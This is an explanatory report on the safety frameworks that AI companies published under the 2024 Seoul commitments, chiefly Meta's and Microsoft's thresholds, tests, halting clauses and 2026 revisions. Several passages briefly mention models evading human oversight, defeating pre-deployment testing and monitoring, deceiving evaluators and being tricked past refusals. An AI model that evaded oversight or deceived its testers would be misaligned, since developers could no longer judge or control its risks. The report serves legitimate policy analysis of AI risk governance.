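# The AI safety frameworks published for the Seoul commitments' Paris deadline

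## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, and named sixteen companies that had made them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will assess and manage those risks, by the next summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had such a document. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published their first in the days around the Paris opening, though xAI's was a draft.

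The summit series had begun in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where governments and AI companies met to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. The Seoul summit was quieter. Mia Leslie, writing for the Institute for the Future of Work, noted that companies sent legal representatives instead of chief executives and that the organisers had dropped the word "safety" from the summit's title. Even so, *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, ranks the company commitments as the summit's most significant result.

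### How a safety framework works

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) describe these documents as policies for keeping the risks of frontier AI at an acceptable level. "Frontier" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. The risks they mean are catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a loss of human control over the AI system. They set the threshold for a catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and admit that the figures are somewhat arbitrary.

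An invented example shows how the parts fit together. The threat a company fears is that an amateur will use its model to break into the computers that run a city's water plant. The company then writes down a capability threshold, which describes a level of dangerous ability at which it must add safeguards or stop. In this case, the model reaches the threshold if it can help a person without training in computer security take control of the plant, when the same person would fail with a search engine and a month of free time. The threshold includes the comparison with a search engine because a model that only repeats what anyone can look up gives the attacker no uplift, the field's word for extra help beyond what other tools already give.

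To find out whether a new model has crossed the threshold, the company builds a replica of the control system, recruits a hundred untrained people and gives the model to fifty of them. If two people break in without the model and three with it, the company carries on as before, but if twenty break in with it, the model has crossed the threshold. All fifty people with the model may fail even though it is capable of helping them, because the testers used a version that refuses hostile requests or left out software tools a real attacker would add. Many frameworks therefore include promises about elicitation, which is the effort made in testing to bring out everything a model can do.

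Once the model has crossed the threshold, the company must apply mitigations. It trains the model to refuse such requests, restricts who may use it, and guards the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model and train it to stop refusing. Then the company repeats the trial with the safeguards on. If twenty people still get in, the halting clause applies, and the company has promised to withhold the model from release or, in a stronger version, to stop developing it. METR, an American non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities and introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023, counts the two versions as separate elements in the March edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under the weaker version, a company can keep a dangerous model on its own servers and continue training it.

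The company decides for itself whether five break-ins are too many, or twenty, because there is no universal standard for acceptable risk, as Alaga and colleagues point out. METR found that this was still true in March 2025.

### The eight paragraphs

The UK government's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has changed since it was first published. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, preserves the September 2024 text in its own *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). That version has a preamble, eight paragraphs numbered I to VIII under three "outcomes", and a short set of definitions.

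In the preamble, the companies commit to developing and deploying frontier models responsibly, and to showing how they have done so by publishing a framework. They also affirm eight existing good practices, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), paying attention to insider threats, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound. These practices are separate from the framework, which covers only severe risks.

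Five of the eight paragraphs fall under the first outcome, that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. In paragraph I, companies commit to assessing a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They take into account what the model can do, where people will use it, how well the mitigations work and, where the companies see fit, outside evaluators' results.

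In paragraph II, the most demanding, the companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, "would be deemed intolerable", and to monitor how close their models are to those thresholds. Each company should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government, when setting its thresholds, which should be consistent with international agreements. It should also explain how it chose them and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

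Under paragraph III, companies promise to explain how they will choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights. Under paragraph IV, they set out explicit processes for a model that reaches a threshold, and continue developing and deploying it only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation suffices, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under paragraph V, they promise to keep investing in their ability to do all this and to contribute to emerging standards.

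Paragraph VI covers the second outcome, accountability. Companies promise to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to the work and to keep their internal governance under review. Paragraphs VII and VIII cover the third outcome, transparency. Under VII, companies promise to tell the public how they are implementing paragraphs I to VI, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They also promise to share further detail with governments "as appropriate". Under VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it.

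### What the text fixed and what it left open

To keep these commitments, a company had to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples. It also had to publish its mitigations, its process for handling a model that reached a threshold, and a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not reduce. The thresholds and the promise to stop distinguish the document from most other industry pledges. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compares it with similar commitments that Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Some of the wording is identical, but Singer sees red lines as the core of the Seoul document, whereas the Chinese companies promised more on data security and open-source models.

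The commitments left almost everything else to each company. They set no length for the frameworks, listed no risk domains and did not define "severe". Governments came closer to a definition a day later, when 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement that gave two examples, help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul*. The companies had not signed that statement, and some already had other risks in mind. On the day the commitments were announced, Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, welcomed them and listed disinformation, data security and bias among the "most pressing concerns".

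The definitions let a company base a threshold on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or some other factor. They set one constraint, which is also a useful standard for judging the frameworks that followed: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A threshold like the one for the water plant meets that standard, while a bare promise to avoid unacceptable harm would not.

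The commitments apply only to frontier models, so the definition of frontier AI left another gap. A signatory whose models trailed the leaders could argue that it had nothing yet for a framework to cover. The organisers of a later drafting conference took this case seriously enough to invite papers on the difficulties of companies that had not yet produced a frontier system.

Under the commitments, each company judges its own compliance. It assesses its own models, decides whether the remaining risk is below its own threshold, and explains what part outsiders play, "if at all". The text calls the commitments voluntary, sets no penalty for breaking them, and assigns no inspector or court to check them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the summit's scientific report, wrote in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*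 that the commitment "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

There were reasons for doubt at the time. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* noted that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release, but that three of them had not done so by late April 2024, according to Politico. When the magazine asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, the ministry replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves". An Effective Altruism Forum post, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, was more positive about the promise but complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing frameworks contained or whether companies followed them.

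In February 2025, no law required the companies to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. California's Senate Bill 53, which the December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes, later required this of large frontier developers.

### The deadline

The companies promised "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France", without giving a calendar date. The UK government said in a press release the same day that companies would take advice on their thresholds, which would then come out "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France in early 2025". On 22 May it again used "ahead of" rather than "by", but about the frameworks as a whole.

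The commitments called for frameworks "by" the summit, while the press release said "ahead of" it. The difference is small, but it matters because several companies published close to the summit. "By" most naturally means by the opening on 10 February, so a framework published that morning would be on time under the commitments but late under the press release. The companies agreed only to the commitments, so they should be held to that wording.

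### Who signed, and when

Nine of the sixteen original signatories are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The other seven are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. No other Chinese company signed in Seoul, although, according to Singer, the organisers had approached others before the summit.

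Four more companies joined later: Magic, an American start-up that builds AI for writing code; the chip designer Nvidia; and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The UK government added organisations to its page only once, on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a news service on regulation, reported the four names that day, but the ministry did not answer its questions. Nobody seems to have published a joining date for any of the four. The archived list from September 2024 has only the original sixteen, and on 28 January 2025 Singer still counted sixteen and hoped that more Chinese companies would sign in Paris. Any of the four may have agreed privately some weeks earlier, but the public could not have known before 7 February.

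The main dates between the promise and the deadline are these:

- 21 May 2024: the British and South Korean governments announce the commitments.
- 22 May 2024: 27 countries and the European Union agree to work on shared risk thresholds, with proposals to discuss before Paris.
- July 2024: Magic, not yet a signatory, publishes a framework.
- August 2024: METR publishes a comparison of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks.
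- 19 September 2024: the British government announces a conference to help companies with their drafts.
- 21 and 22 November 2024: the dates set for that conference, in the San Francisco Bay Area.
- December 2024: seventeen Chinese companies, DeepSeek among them, sign the domestic commitments that Singer describes.
- 7 February 2025: the British government adds the four new signatories to its list.
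- 10 and 11 February 2025: the Paris AI Action Summit.

The November conference was the main organised help with drafting. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* described a day and a half of workshops for signatories and researchers. Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), the state body that tests advanced models, ran the conference with the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research group behind the grading rubric. The call for papers, still available in the institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, went to about a hundred invited people. Signatories could bring a full or partial draft and ask for comments.

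The organisers arranged the topics in their call by the numbers of the Seoul paragraphs, and some of the questions were basic. Under paragraph II they asked whether thresholds should rest on capabilities alone, how to validate them, and "Who should set thresholds and why?" The companies had promised six months earlier to set thresholds. A company that waited for this discussion before drafting its framework would have had eleven weeks left before the Paris deadline, though nothing in the call shows that any company waited.

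Anthropic had published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, the month of the summit. *From Turing to Tomorrow* names those three documents as the inspiration for the commitments, which largely described what these companies already did. The other thirteen original signatories had a little under nine months to produce a first framework. Of the companies that joined later, Magic already had its framework ready. Nvidia, MiniMax and 01.AI had only a weekend before the deadline, if they really joined on the day the list changed.

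## Meta: thresholds defined by catastrophic outcomes

Meta was one of the thirteen original signatories that still had to write a first framework. On 3 February 2025, a week before the Paris summit opened, Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* and said it fulfilled the company's Seoul commitment.

Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, so a rule about withholding models mattered more for it than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers. In its announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta wrote that open-sourcing AI is "not optional" because America's technological leadership and national security depend on it. Yet the framework sets conditions under which Meta would withhold a model. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called this a "refreshing concession".

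### From a catastrophe to a test

Meta calls its method "outcomes-led". Some developers had defined their thresholds by what a model can do, whereas Meta begins with a harm it wants to prevent and works back to the abilities that would make it possible. One of its six outcomes, fraud on a large scale, shows the steps:

1. Meta names the catastrophic outcome, in this case widespread economic damage from long-running scams.
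2. With experts, it works out a threat scenario. Here, criminals automate a whole swindle, from winning the victim's trust to moving the money, for much less than such services cost on the black market.
3. It lists the abilities a model would need, such as using websites and other software and carrying out plans with many steps.
4. It tests an early version of the model for those abilities. If the model falls short, training continues.
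5. If the model is good enough at all of them, Meta runs further tests to find out whether it would "uniquely enable" the scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without this particular model.

A threat scenario covers only one essential part of the path to a catastrophe. Meta reasons that if its model cannot get anyone through that part, nobody can use the model to cause the catastrophe. This holds if every path runs through the part Meta tests, but attackers may find a path that Meta has not thought of. Yet Meta writes that after a negative test "we know" that the model cannot bring about the outcome.

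The framework has three outcomes for cyber attacks and three for chemical and biological weapons:

| Outcome | Threat scenario |
|---|---|
| Cyber 1: automated break-in, from start to finish, at a large company that follows best security practice | Attackers hold the company to ransom or steal its most valuable secrets, cheaply or quickly |
| Cyber 2: automated discovery and use of critical unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them | The model finds flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more |
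| Cyber 3: widespread economic damage through fraud | Criminals automate entire scams |
| CB 1: spread of known medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill | Small groups learn to carry out complex scientific and laboratory work |
| CB 2: spread of high-impact biological weapons, equal to known agents, to highly skilled people | A well-funded group produces such an agent at scale, or makes a weaker one as dangerous |
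| CB 3: development of high-impact biological weapons with new capabilities | A group with extensive resources develops a new agent meaningfully faster |

Meta's framework includes an outcome only if it meets four criteria. It must be *plausible*, meaning that Meta can trace how it would come about and simulate at least one scenario along the way. It must be *catastrophic*, meaning large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible. It must be *net new*, meaning that nobody can already bring it about at that scale, cost or level of skill with existing tools. It must also be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel the harm at once or have no feasible way to repair it. Fraud fits this last criterion badly, because scams unfold over weeks, and courts and banks can return some of the money.

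Meta gives several reasons for starting from outcomes. The same ability can be used for good or harm, so a threshold based on ability alone would exaggerate the danger of useful models. The outcomes worth preventing also tend to stay the same while abilities change quickly. And a short list lets the company concentrate on the most urgent dangers instead of "theoretical risks" that its technology may never present. The outcomes have lasted so far, as all six reappear in Meta's 2026 framework, some reworded.

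### Release, hold back or stop

Meta assigns each frontier model to one of three levels:

| Level | Condition | Access | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | No significant uplift towards a threat scenario | Depends on the release plan | Release |
| High | Significant uplift, but not enough to carry out any scenario | A core research team | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate |
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the proposed deployment context | A small number of experts | Stop development |

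The critical level contains the halting clause that the Seoul commitments required. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay by Joe Collman, Joe Rogero and William Brewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds most frameworks badly inadequate but credits Meta for stating the clause explicitly.

"Stop" begins as a pause, during which Meta looks for mitigations and checks whether any other obstacle would have to be overcome before the catastrophe could happen. For example, a model might be able to guide a small group through the laboratory work for a weapon, but the group would still have to obtain restricted materials. Meta would add that obstacle to the framework as a new threat scenario and test the model again. If the model cannot help with the materials, it can drop to the high level, where the ban on release still applies. This is reasonable,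 because laboratory skill alone is not enough to make a weapon, but it allows Meta to move the threshold after a model has crossed it. If Meta finds no further obstacle, it promises not to develop the model further until it has identified adequate mitigations.

For models below the critical level, Meta also weighs the benefits. It argues that a company that considers only risk may choose safeguards that destroy the technology's value. That concern is reasonable, but Meta gives no method for the weighing and accepts that some of it will be subjective. It also does not explain how benefits could count in favour of releasing a high-risk model when the rule for that level is "do not release".

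### What Meta left to its own judgement

Meta chooses tests according to a model's abilities and the latest research instead of using a fixed set, because it considers the science of testing young and expects today's tests to be out of date soon. It names one test of its own, CyberSecEval, but doesn't say what score would count as dangerous.

It also gives no figure for uplift. Meta explains in a footnote that the science does not yet allow "definitive quantitative metrics" and that senior managers approve the final assessment. There is no figure at the earlier stage either, where experts deliberate on whether a model's abilities are "sufficient" to require closer study.

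Meta describes each threat scenario in a sentence or two and withholds the detailed steps while it works out how to balance openness against security. Withholding the steps is easier to defend, because the Seoul commitments allow secrecy where publication would increase risk, and a full scenario for a biological attack would be close to a set of instructions.

At the critical level, Meta promises to protect a model against theft only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". It attaches no such condition at the high level, so the exception for cost applies only to the models that would do the most harm if stolen.

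The Seoul commitments required that it be "possible to assess" whether a threshold had been breached. Meta's managers can make that judgment under its framework, but an outsider with the same test results could not check it. This problem was common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies for the research group SaferAI, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

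The framework is unclear about which models it covers. In the introduction, Meta applies it to models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, as the Seoul commitments do. In the appendix, Meta defines frontier models as only those that exceed the most advanced ones. By that definition, a model that only matched them would not need to be assessed under the framework.

### Testing the objections

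Meta has to stop development only if it cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", and Meta proposes that context. For example, if a model would let a small group make a weapon once anyone could download the weights, Meta could plan instead to offer it only through its own apps, with filters on questions and answers, and decide that the risk was now manageable. The model would no longer count as critical, and development could continue.

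The wording does allow this, and it is not necessarily an evasion. A filtered model on Meta's servers is safer than one that anybody can alter, so a halting clause is of some use if it pushes the company to keep dangerous weights private. But the clause does little about dangers that arise before any release, such as theft of the weights. It also leaves a gap in the levels. A model that would uniquely enable a scenario, but whose risk Meta can mitigate, does not meet the table's definition of critical. It is not high either, because a high model by definition does not enable any scenario. Elsewhere in the framework, however, Meta assigns every model that would uniquely enable a scenario to the critical level.

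The boundary between high and critical is also unclear. Meta's framework rates a model high if it makes a scenario easier and critical if it makes the scenario possible. Suppose that, out of ten small groups, one can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with textbooks and the internet, and eight can with the model's help. The model clearly provides significant uplift, but whether it "uniquely enables" the scenario depends on how Meta interprets the one success without it. If that success is enough to show that the scenario could occur anyway, almost no model will be critical. If Meta looks instead at the seven additional successes, nearly every model that provides significant uplift will be critical, and the two levels will merge. Meta forbids release at both levels, so the choice mainly affects whether development stops.

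The Center for AI Policy asked what "uniquely" would mean if another model could also enable the attack. Meta's appendix gives the lenient answer, that the scenario must be one that would not occur without "this particular model". If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's does not uniquely enable the attack. The definition of uplift has the same effect, since Meta compares people who have its model with people who have "existing AI models" as well as books and the internet. Several companies could each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and none would find much uplift, even if the total increase in danger over a few years were large.

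The Center also objected that a model reaches a threshold only if it has all the abilities needed for an attack, so help with one important step would not count. This is true of the critical level but not the high one, where significant help with "key capabilities or tasks" is enough.

The Center's broadest complaint was that Meta considers only misuse by people and neglects agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps. Agents are central to Meta's cyber scenarios, where a model breaks into a network or runs a scam without human help, but a criminal always sets it to work. No outcome covers a model that escapes its developer's control. Meta mentions deception only as something that could make test results unreliable, and automated AI research only as something that could make a model more capable. The Center was more positive about the range of attackers Meta considers, which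 includes both states and private groups.

Collman and colleagues trace the omission to the *plausible* criterion. Meta excludes any disaster whose path it cannot identify and simulate, although failing to find a path is only weak evidence that none exists. Meta promises periodic workshops to look for new outcomes, including some in "entirely novel risk domains", but any new outcome must meet the same criterion. The objection is strong for loss of control, where the danger comes partly from behaviour that nobody foresaw.

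### The 2026 successor

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first framework on 7 April 2026. Its change log lists no revision in between, although the AGORA archive's copy of the first framework is labelled "Version 1.1". By April 2026, Meta had become more cautious about releasing models openly. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it made open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*).

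The new framework accompanied Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's new superintelligence unit. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's own benchmark results showed that the model was competitive with the leading models on many tasks but did not beat them on every task. Meta could therefore have argued that Muse Spark fell outside the old appendix's definition. The new definition also covers any model likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier ones in a dangerous field, and any model trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

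In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta called the new version of its framework "more rigorous", and in several respects it is. The main test is now whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which means it must be a material factor but need not be indispensable. An outcome is now *net new* if people could not bring it about without general-purpose AI, so it can still count as net new when a competitor's model already makes it possible. However, the definition of an uplift study still lets the comparison group use existing AI models.

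Meta also added loss of control as a risk domain. It tests whether a model could defeat the controls people rely on, which are testing before deployment and monitoring during use, rather than predicting particular disasters. This allowed Meta to cover a danger whose absence critics had noted in 2025 while keeping all four of its old criteria. The new framework also names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the responsible officials, and commits Meta to publishing a report with each frontier release.

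Meta has also published some numbers. If a model solves at least 75% of the simple hacking exercises in any category, with ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it until Meta has run harder tests. For biological weapons, Meta offers an illustrative standard for safeguards, under which the model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on a set of dangerous questions. When users try typical tricks to get round the model's training, the standard drops to 40%, which is low for a danger that Meta calls catastrophic.

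But the consequences attached to the levels became softer. "Stop" at the critical level is now "Develop with Mitigations", and "Do not release" at the high level is now "Deploy with mitigations". The change at the high level is smaller than it sounds, because the 2025 framework also called for reducing a high risk to moderate, the level at which Meta could release. The new version is somewhat stricter about proof, since Meta must implement and validate its mitigations before deployment.

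The critical level lost more. Its plain instruction to stop is gone, and the table now permits further development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels". Meta explains later in the document that safeguards must first reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A model can now be classed as critical because it is dangerous during development, whatever the release plan, which partly answers the objection about deployment contexts. The exception for security that is not "commercially practicable" remains.

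Meta soon applied the new rule to Muse Spark 1.1. On 9 July 2026, Meta (2026) reported that it could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, reached the high level for both cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. It judged that its mitigations had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower, and released the model.

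## Microsoft: a two-stage test for dangerous capabilities

Microsoft published its first safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 8 February 2025, two days before the Paris summit opened. Microsoft writes in the opening paragraph that the framework has "its genesis" in the Seoul commitments, though the company might have written something similar without them.

The date comes from the change log on the last page. METR's list of company policies, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *METR's Analysis of Frontier AI Safety Cases (FAISC)*, gives the same day, but METR may have copied it from the document. In a later policy paper, Microsoft placed the announcement "during the Paris AI Action Summit", which would mean 10 or 11 February. Both can be true if Microsoft posted the document on the Saturday and presented it in Paris. Natasha Crampton, the company's Chief Responsible AI Officer,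 led its delegation there. Her post a week later, *Action on AI beyond the AI Action Summit* (Crampton, 2025), mentioned the framework once, as an example of what AI companies were doing internally.

Unlike Meta, Microsoft relied heavily on OpenAI's frontier models. Microsoft asked readers of its *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) to combine its answers with OpenAI's for a full account of the OpenAI models in Microsoft's products. The 2025 framework applies to "Microsoft's most advanced AI models" and does not mention OpenAI. It therefore seems not to cover models that Microsoft builds into its products but did not develop.

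### The first stage: benchmarks

Microsoft develops many models, and it designs a good number of them to be fast and cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. The first stage, which it calls the leading indicator assessment, picks out the few that need a closer look. Microsoft tests a model on benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks with a score, for six general abilities:

- general reasoning
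- scientific and mathematical reasoning
- reasoning over long texts
- spatial understanding
- autonomy, planning and the use of tools
- advanced software engineering

Microsoft sets three conditions for a benchmark. The best models should typically score below 70%, because a test that nearly all of them pass cannot show further progress. The benchmark should measure an advanced ability, such as mathematical reasoning, rather than an application, such as predicting financial markets. It also needs enough questions to even out the randomness in a model's answers.

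A model enters the first stage if a team is optimising it for frontier capabilities, if Microsoft expects it to have them, or if its pre-training (the initial phase, in which it learns from a large body of data) took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Microsoft admits that computing power predicts ability imperfectly and promises to revisit the threshold, partly because newer techniques improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

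Microsoft runs the benchmarks during and after pre-training, and again before deployment. It then repeats them at least every six months, because fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and new tools can make a finished model more capable.

Only a model that shows "frontier capabilities" goes on to the second stage. Microsoft defines these in a footnote as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one of the six abilities, or any improvement on the best in a majority of them (at least four). A model that matched the best existing performance in all six, or was slightly better in three and equal in the rest, would therefore not go on to the second stage.

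Like the appendix to Meta's first framework, Microsoft's test leaves out models that only match the most capable ones, although the Seoul commitments cover them. Microsoft could fairly argue that such a model adds little danger if attackers can already use an equally capable rival freely, but not if the rival's developer keeps it behind strong safeguards.

The benchmarks are also an indirect test. They work as a warning if dangerous skills grow along with general ability, but extra training on virology might make a model much more useful to an attacker without raising its general scores much. The benchmark for scientific reasoning may or may not detect such a model. Microsoft considers general benchmarks the most useful warning available now and intends to screen more directly for dangerous capabilities as the tests for them mature.

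### The second stage: deeper assessment

In the second stage, Microsoft looks for three "tracked" capabilities. The first two are the ability to give attackers significant help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and the ability to give them significant help towards highly disruptive cyber attacks. The third is advanced autonomy, the ability to complete expert-level tasks alone, including AI research. Meta's 2025 framework had no outcome for advanced autonomy.

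The assessment begins with tests for each capability, including attempts to break through the model's safeguards. Testers record the method, the results and any doubts about the test's validity. Outside experts take part "as appropriate".

Microsoft's promise on elicitation is fairly demanding. Testers fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill, improve their instructions to it, connect it to useful software, or have several copies work together. They must also consider the resources a real attacker could have. If the testers have two weeks and the attacker in their scenario has a year and a large budget, they should estimate what the model could do with the attacker's resources, rather than report only their own results.

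Microsoft then carries out what it calls a holistic risk assessment. It considers how much the model adds to the tools and information people already have, including models whose weights anyone can download. It also considers institutions and other social conditions that affect whether harm would follow. It then gives the model a "pre-mitigation" score of low, medium, high or critical for each tracked capability. Microsoft repeats the whole assessment at least every six months.

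This order is flawed because the holistic assessment includes the effect of possible safeguards in the finished product, yet its score is supposed to describe the model before mitigation. Suppose a model would rate high on cyber attacks, but Microsoft plans to put a good filter in front of it. If the company counts the filter at this point, it can score the model medium and skip the extra security and second assessment that a high score requires. Microsoft may not intend this reading, but nothing in the text rules it out.

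### The thresholds

The four levels, which resemble those in OpenAI's 2023 framework, have these definitions in the appendix:

| Level | Weapons | Cyber attacks | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Does not answer questions about such attacks, or gives only public information | Helps gather public information on threats but cannot meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Completes a few basic tasks, including programming tasks that take a person less than an hour |
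| Medium | Gives an expert with a doctorate some help towards a known weapon | Helps an unskilled person with simple phishing or impersonation by automating parts of the planning, but not the execution | Completes programming tasks worth a few hours of human work but needs a person when something complex goes wrong |
| High | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert with a novel weapon, or to someone with a scientific education with a known one | Gives meaningful uplift to people of low to medium skill in highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Completes varied tasks worth several days of human work and recovers from complex errors, or handles the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level |
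| Critical | Gives meaningful uplift to an expert with a highly dangerous novel weapon, or makes a known one significantly easier for an unskilled person | Gives meaningful uplift to an unskilled person in finding and exploiting major flaws, or enables well-funded experts to attack hardened targets in new ways | Fully automates AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour, greatly speeding it up |

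The autonomy column comes closest to meeting the Seoul requirement that people should be able to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. An outsider can time skilled people on a set of programming tasks and see which tasks the model completes. But Microsoft doesn't say how often the model must succeed, so a model that finishes a three-day task once in ten attempts could be rated medium or high.

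In the other two columns, almost everything depends on the word "meaningful". In the example of the water plant, Microsoft would presumably rate the model high if twenty people broke in with its help, but readers can't tell from the appendix how it would rate the model if five did. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as flexible while the science of assessing these risks is still young. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company it examined, including Microsoft, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*.

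The weapons column also doesn't properly cover models that greatly help experts make known weapons. A model might cut the time a trained virologist needs to produce a known and very dangerous virus from two years to two months. That is far more than the "some" help described at the medium level, but the high level applies to experts only if the weapon is novel. Microsoft could therefore rate the model medium and release it. Arguably, such a model adds less danger than one that helps a beginner, because the expert might have succeeded anyway. Meta took the opposite view and listed the spread of such biological weapons to highly skilled people among its six catastrophic outcomes.

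### Release, pause and who decides

Microsoft can deploy a model only if its risk is low or medium. A model that scores high or critical goes through further review and mitigation, and the company then assesses it again. If the score is still too high, the company keeps working on mitigations.

That work includes security. A model that scores high must be protected against insiders and most criminal groups. Microsoft encrypts the weights, restricts access to them, and has testers simulate attempts to steal them. For a critical model, it promises its highest level of security but admits that the methods need more work. They will "likely" include tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on how fast data can leave the building. Those limits would slow a theft because the weights of a large model are an enormous file.

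The remaining mitigations concern how the model is used. Microsoft trains it to refuse dangerous requests, tells customers what it can and cannot do, monitors for abuse, and may release it to trusted users first. These measures make sense for weapons and cyber attacks but are poorly suited to autonomy. A model that handles the vast majority of coding tasks at expert level rates high for autonomy, but customers would pay for that skill. Training the model to refuse coding tasks would make no sense, and documentation would not make it less capable. Read literally, the rule would keep an excellent programming model off the market until Microsoft had made it worse. Microsoft could instead treat the rating as a measure of the risk that remains after mitigation, but then the definitions in the appendix would no longer be enough to determine a model's rating.

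Microsoft's halting clause commits it to pausing both development and deployment if it finds a risk that it "cannot sufficiently mitigate", until mitigation practices can address the risk. This is the stronger of the two versions of such a clause that METR distinguishes. It is also broader than Meta's, because it applies to any such risk, whatever the model's score or proposed deployment context. But Microsoft does not define "sufficiently" or specify in the clause who must call the pause.

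The "Executive Officers" responsible for Microsoft's AI governance programme, "or their delegates", decide whether to release the model. They receive its scores from before and after mitigation, with a recommendation that must state that the model is now at low or medium risk, that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and that Microsoft can deploy it in a secure and trustworthy way. They must also judge whether the people behind the recommendation made an honest attempt to find out what the model can do. This check is useful because a weak test can produce a low score.

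The framework names none of these officers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a Responsible AI Council under the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, but does not identify the council's members as these officers. Internal auditors and the board oversee the process, and employees can report concerns anonymously, but no outside body has a say in the decision.

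### The 2026 revision

The change log of the first version has a single entry. The log in the February 2026 edition of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* is longer and gives the reason for the update: the European Union had finished its code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California and New York had passed laws on frontier models. The main changes were these:

| | February 2025 | February 2026 |
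|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyber attacks, autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Models that enter the first stage | Those that Microsoft expects to have frontier capabilities, and any with more than 10^26 operations of pre-training | Those subject to frontier requirements in laws such as the EU's, California's and New York's, and those that Microsoft substantially fine-tunes |
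| Timing of the first stage | During and after pre-training, before deployment, then at least every six months | The same, and also after post-training |
| Repeat of the second stage | At least every six months | After material changes to a deployed model's risk profile |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | On adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days of adoption, for all material revisions |

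The thresholds for the original three capabilities stayed the same, as did the release rule, the halting clause and the role of the Executive Officers.

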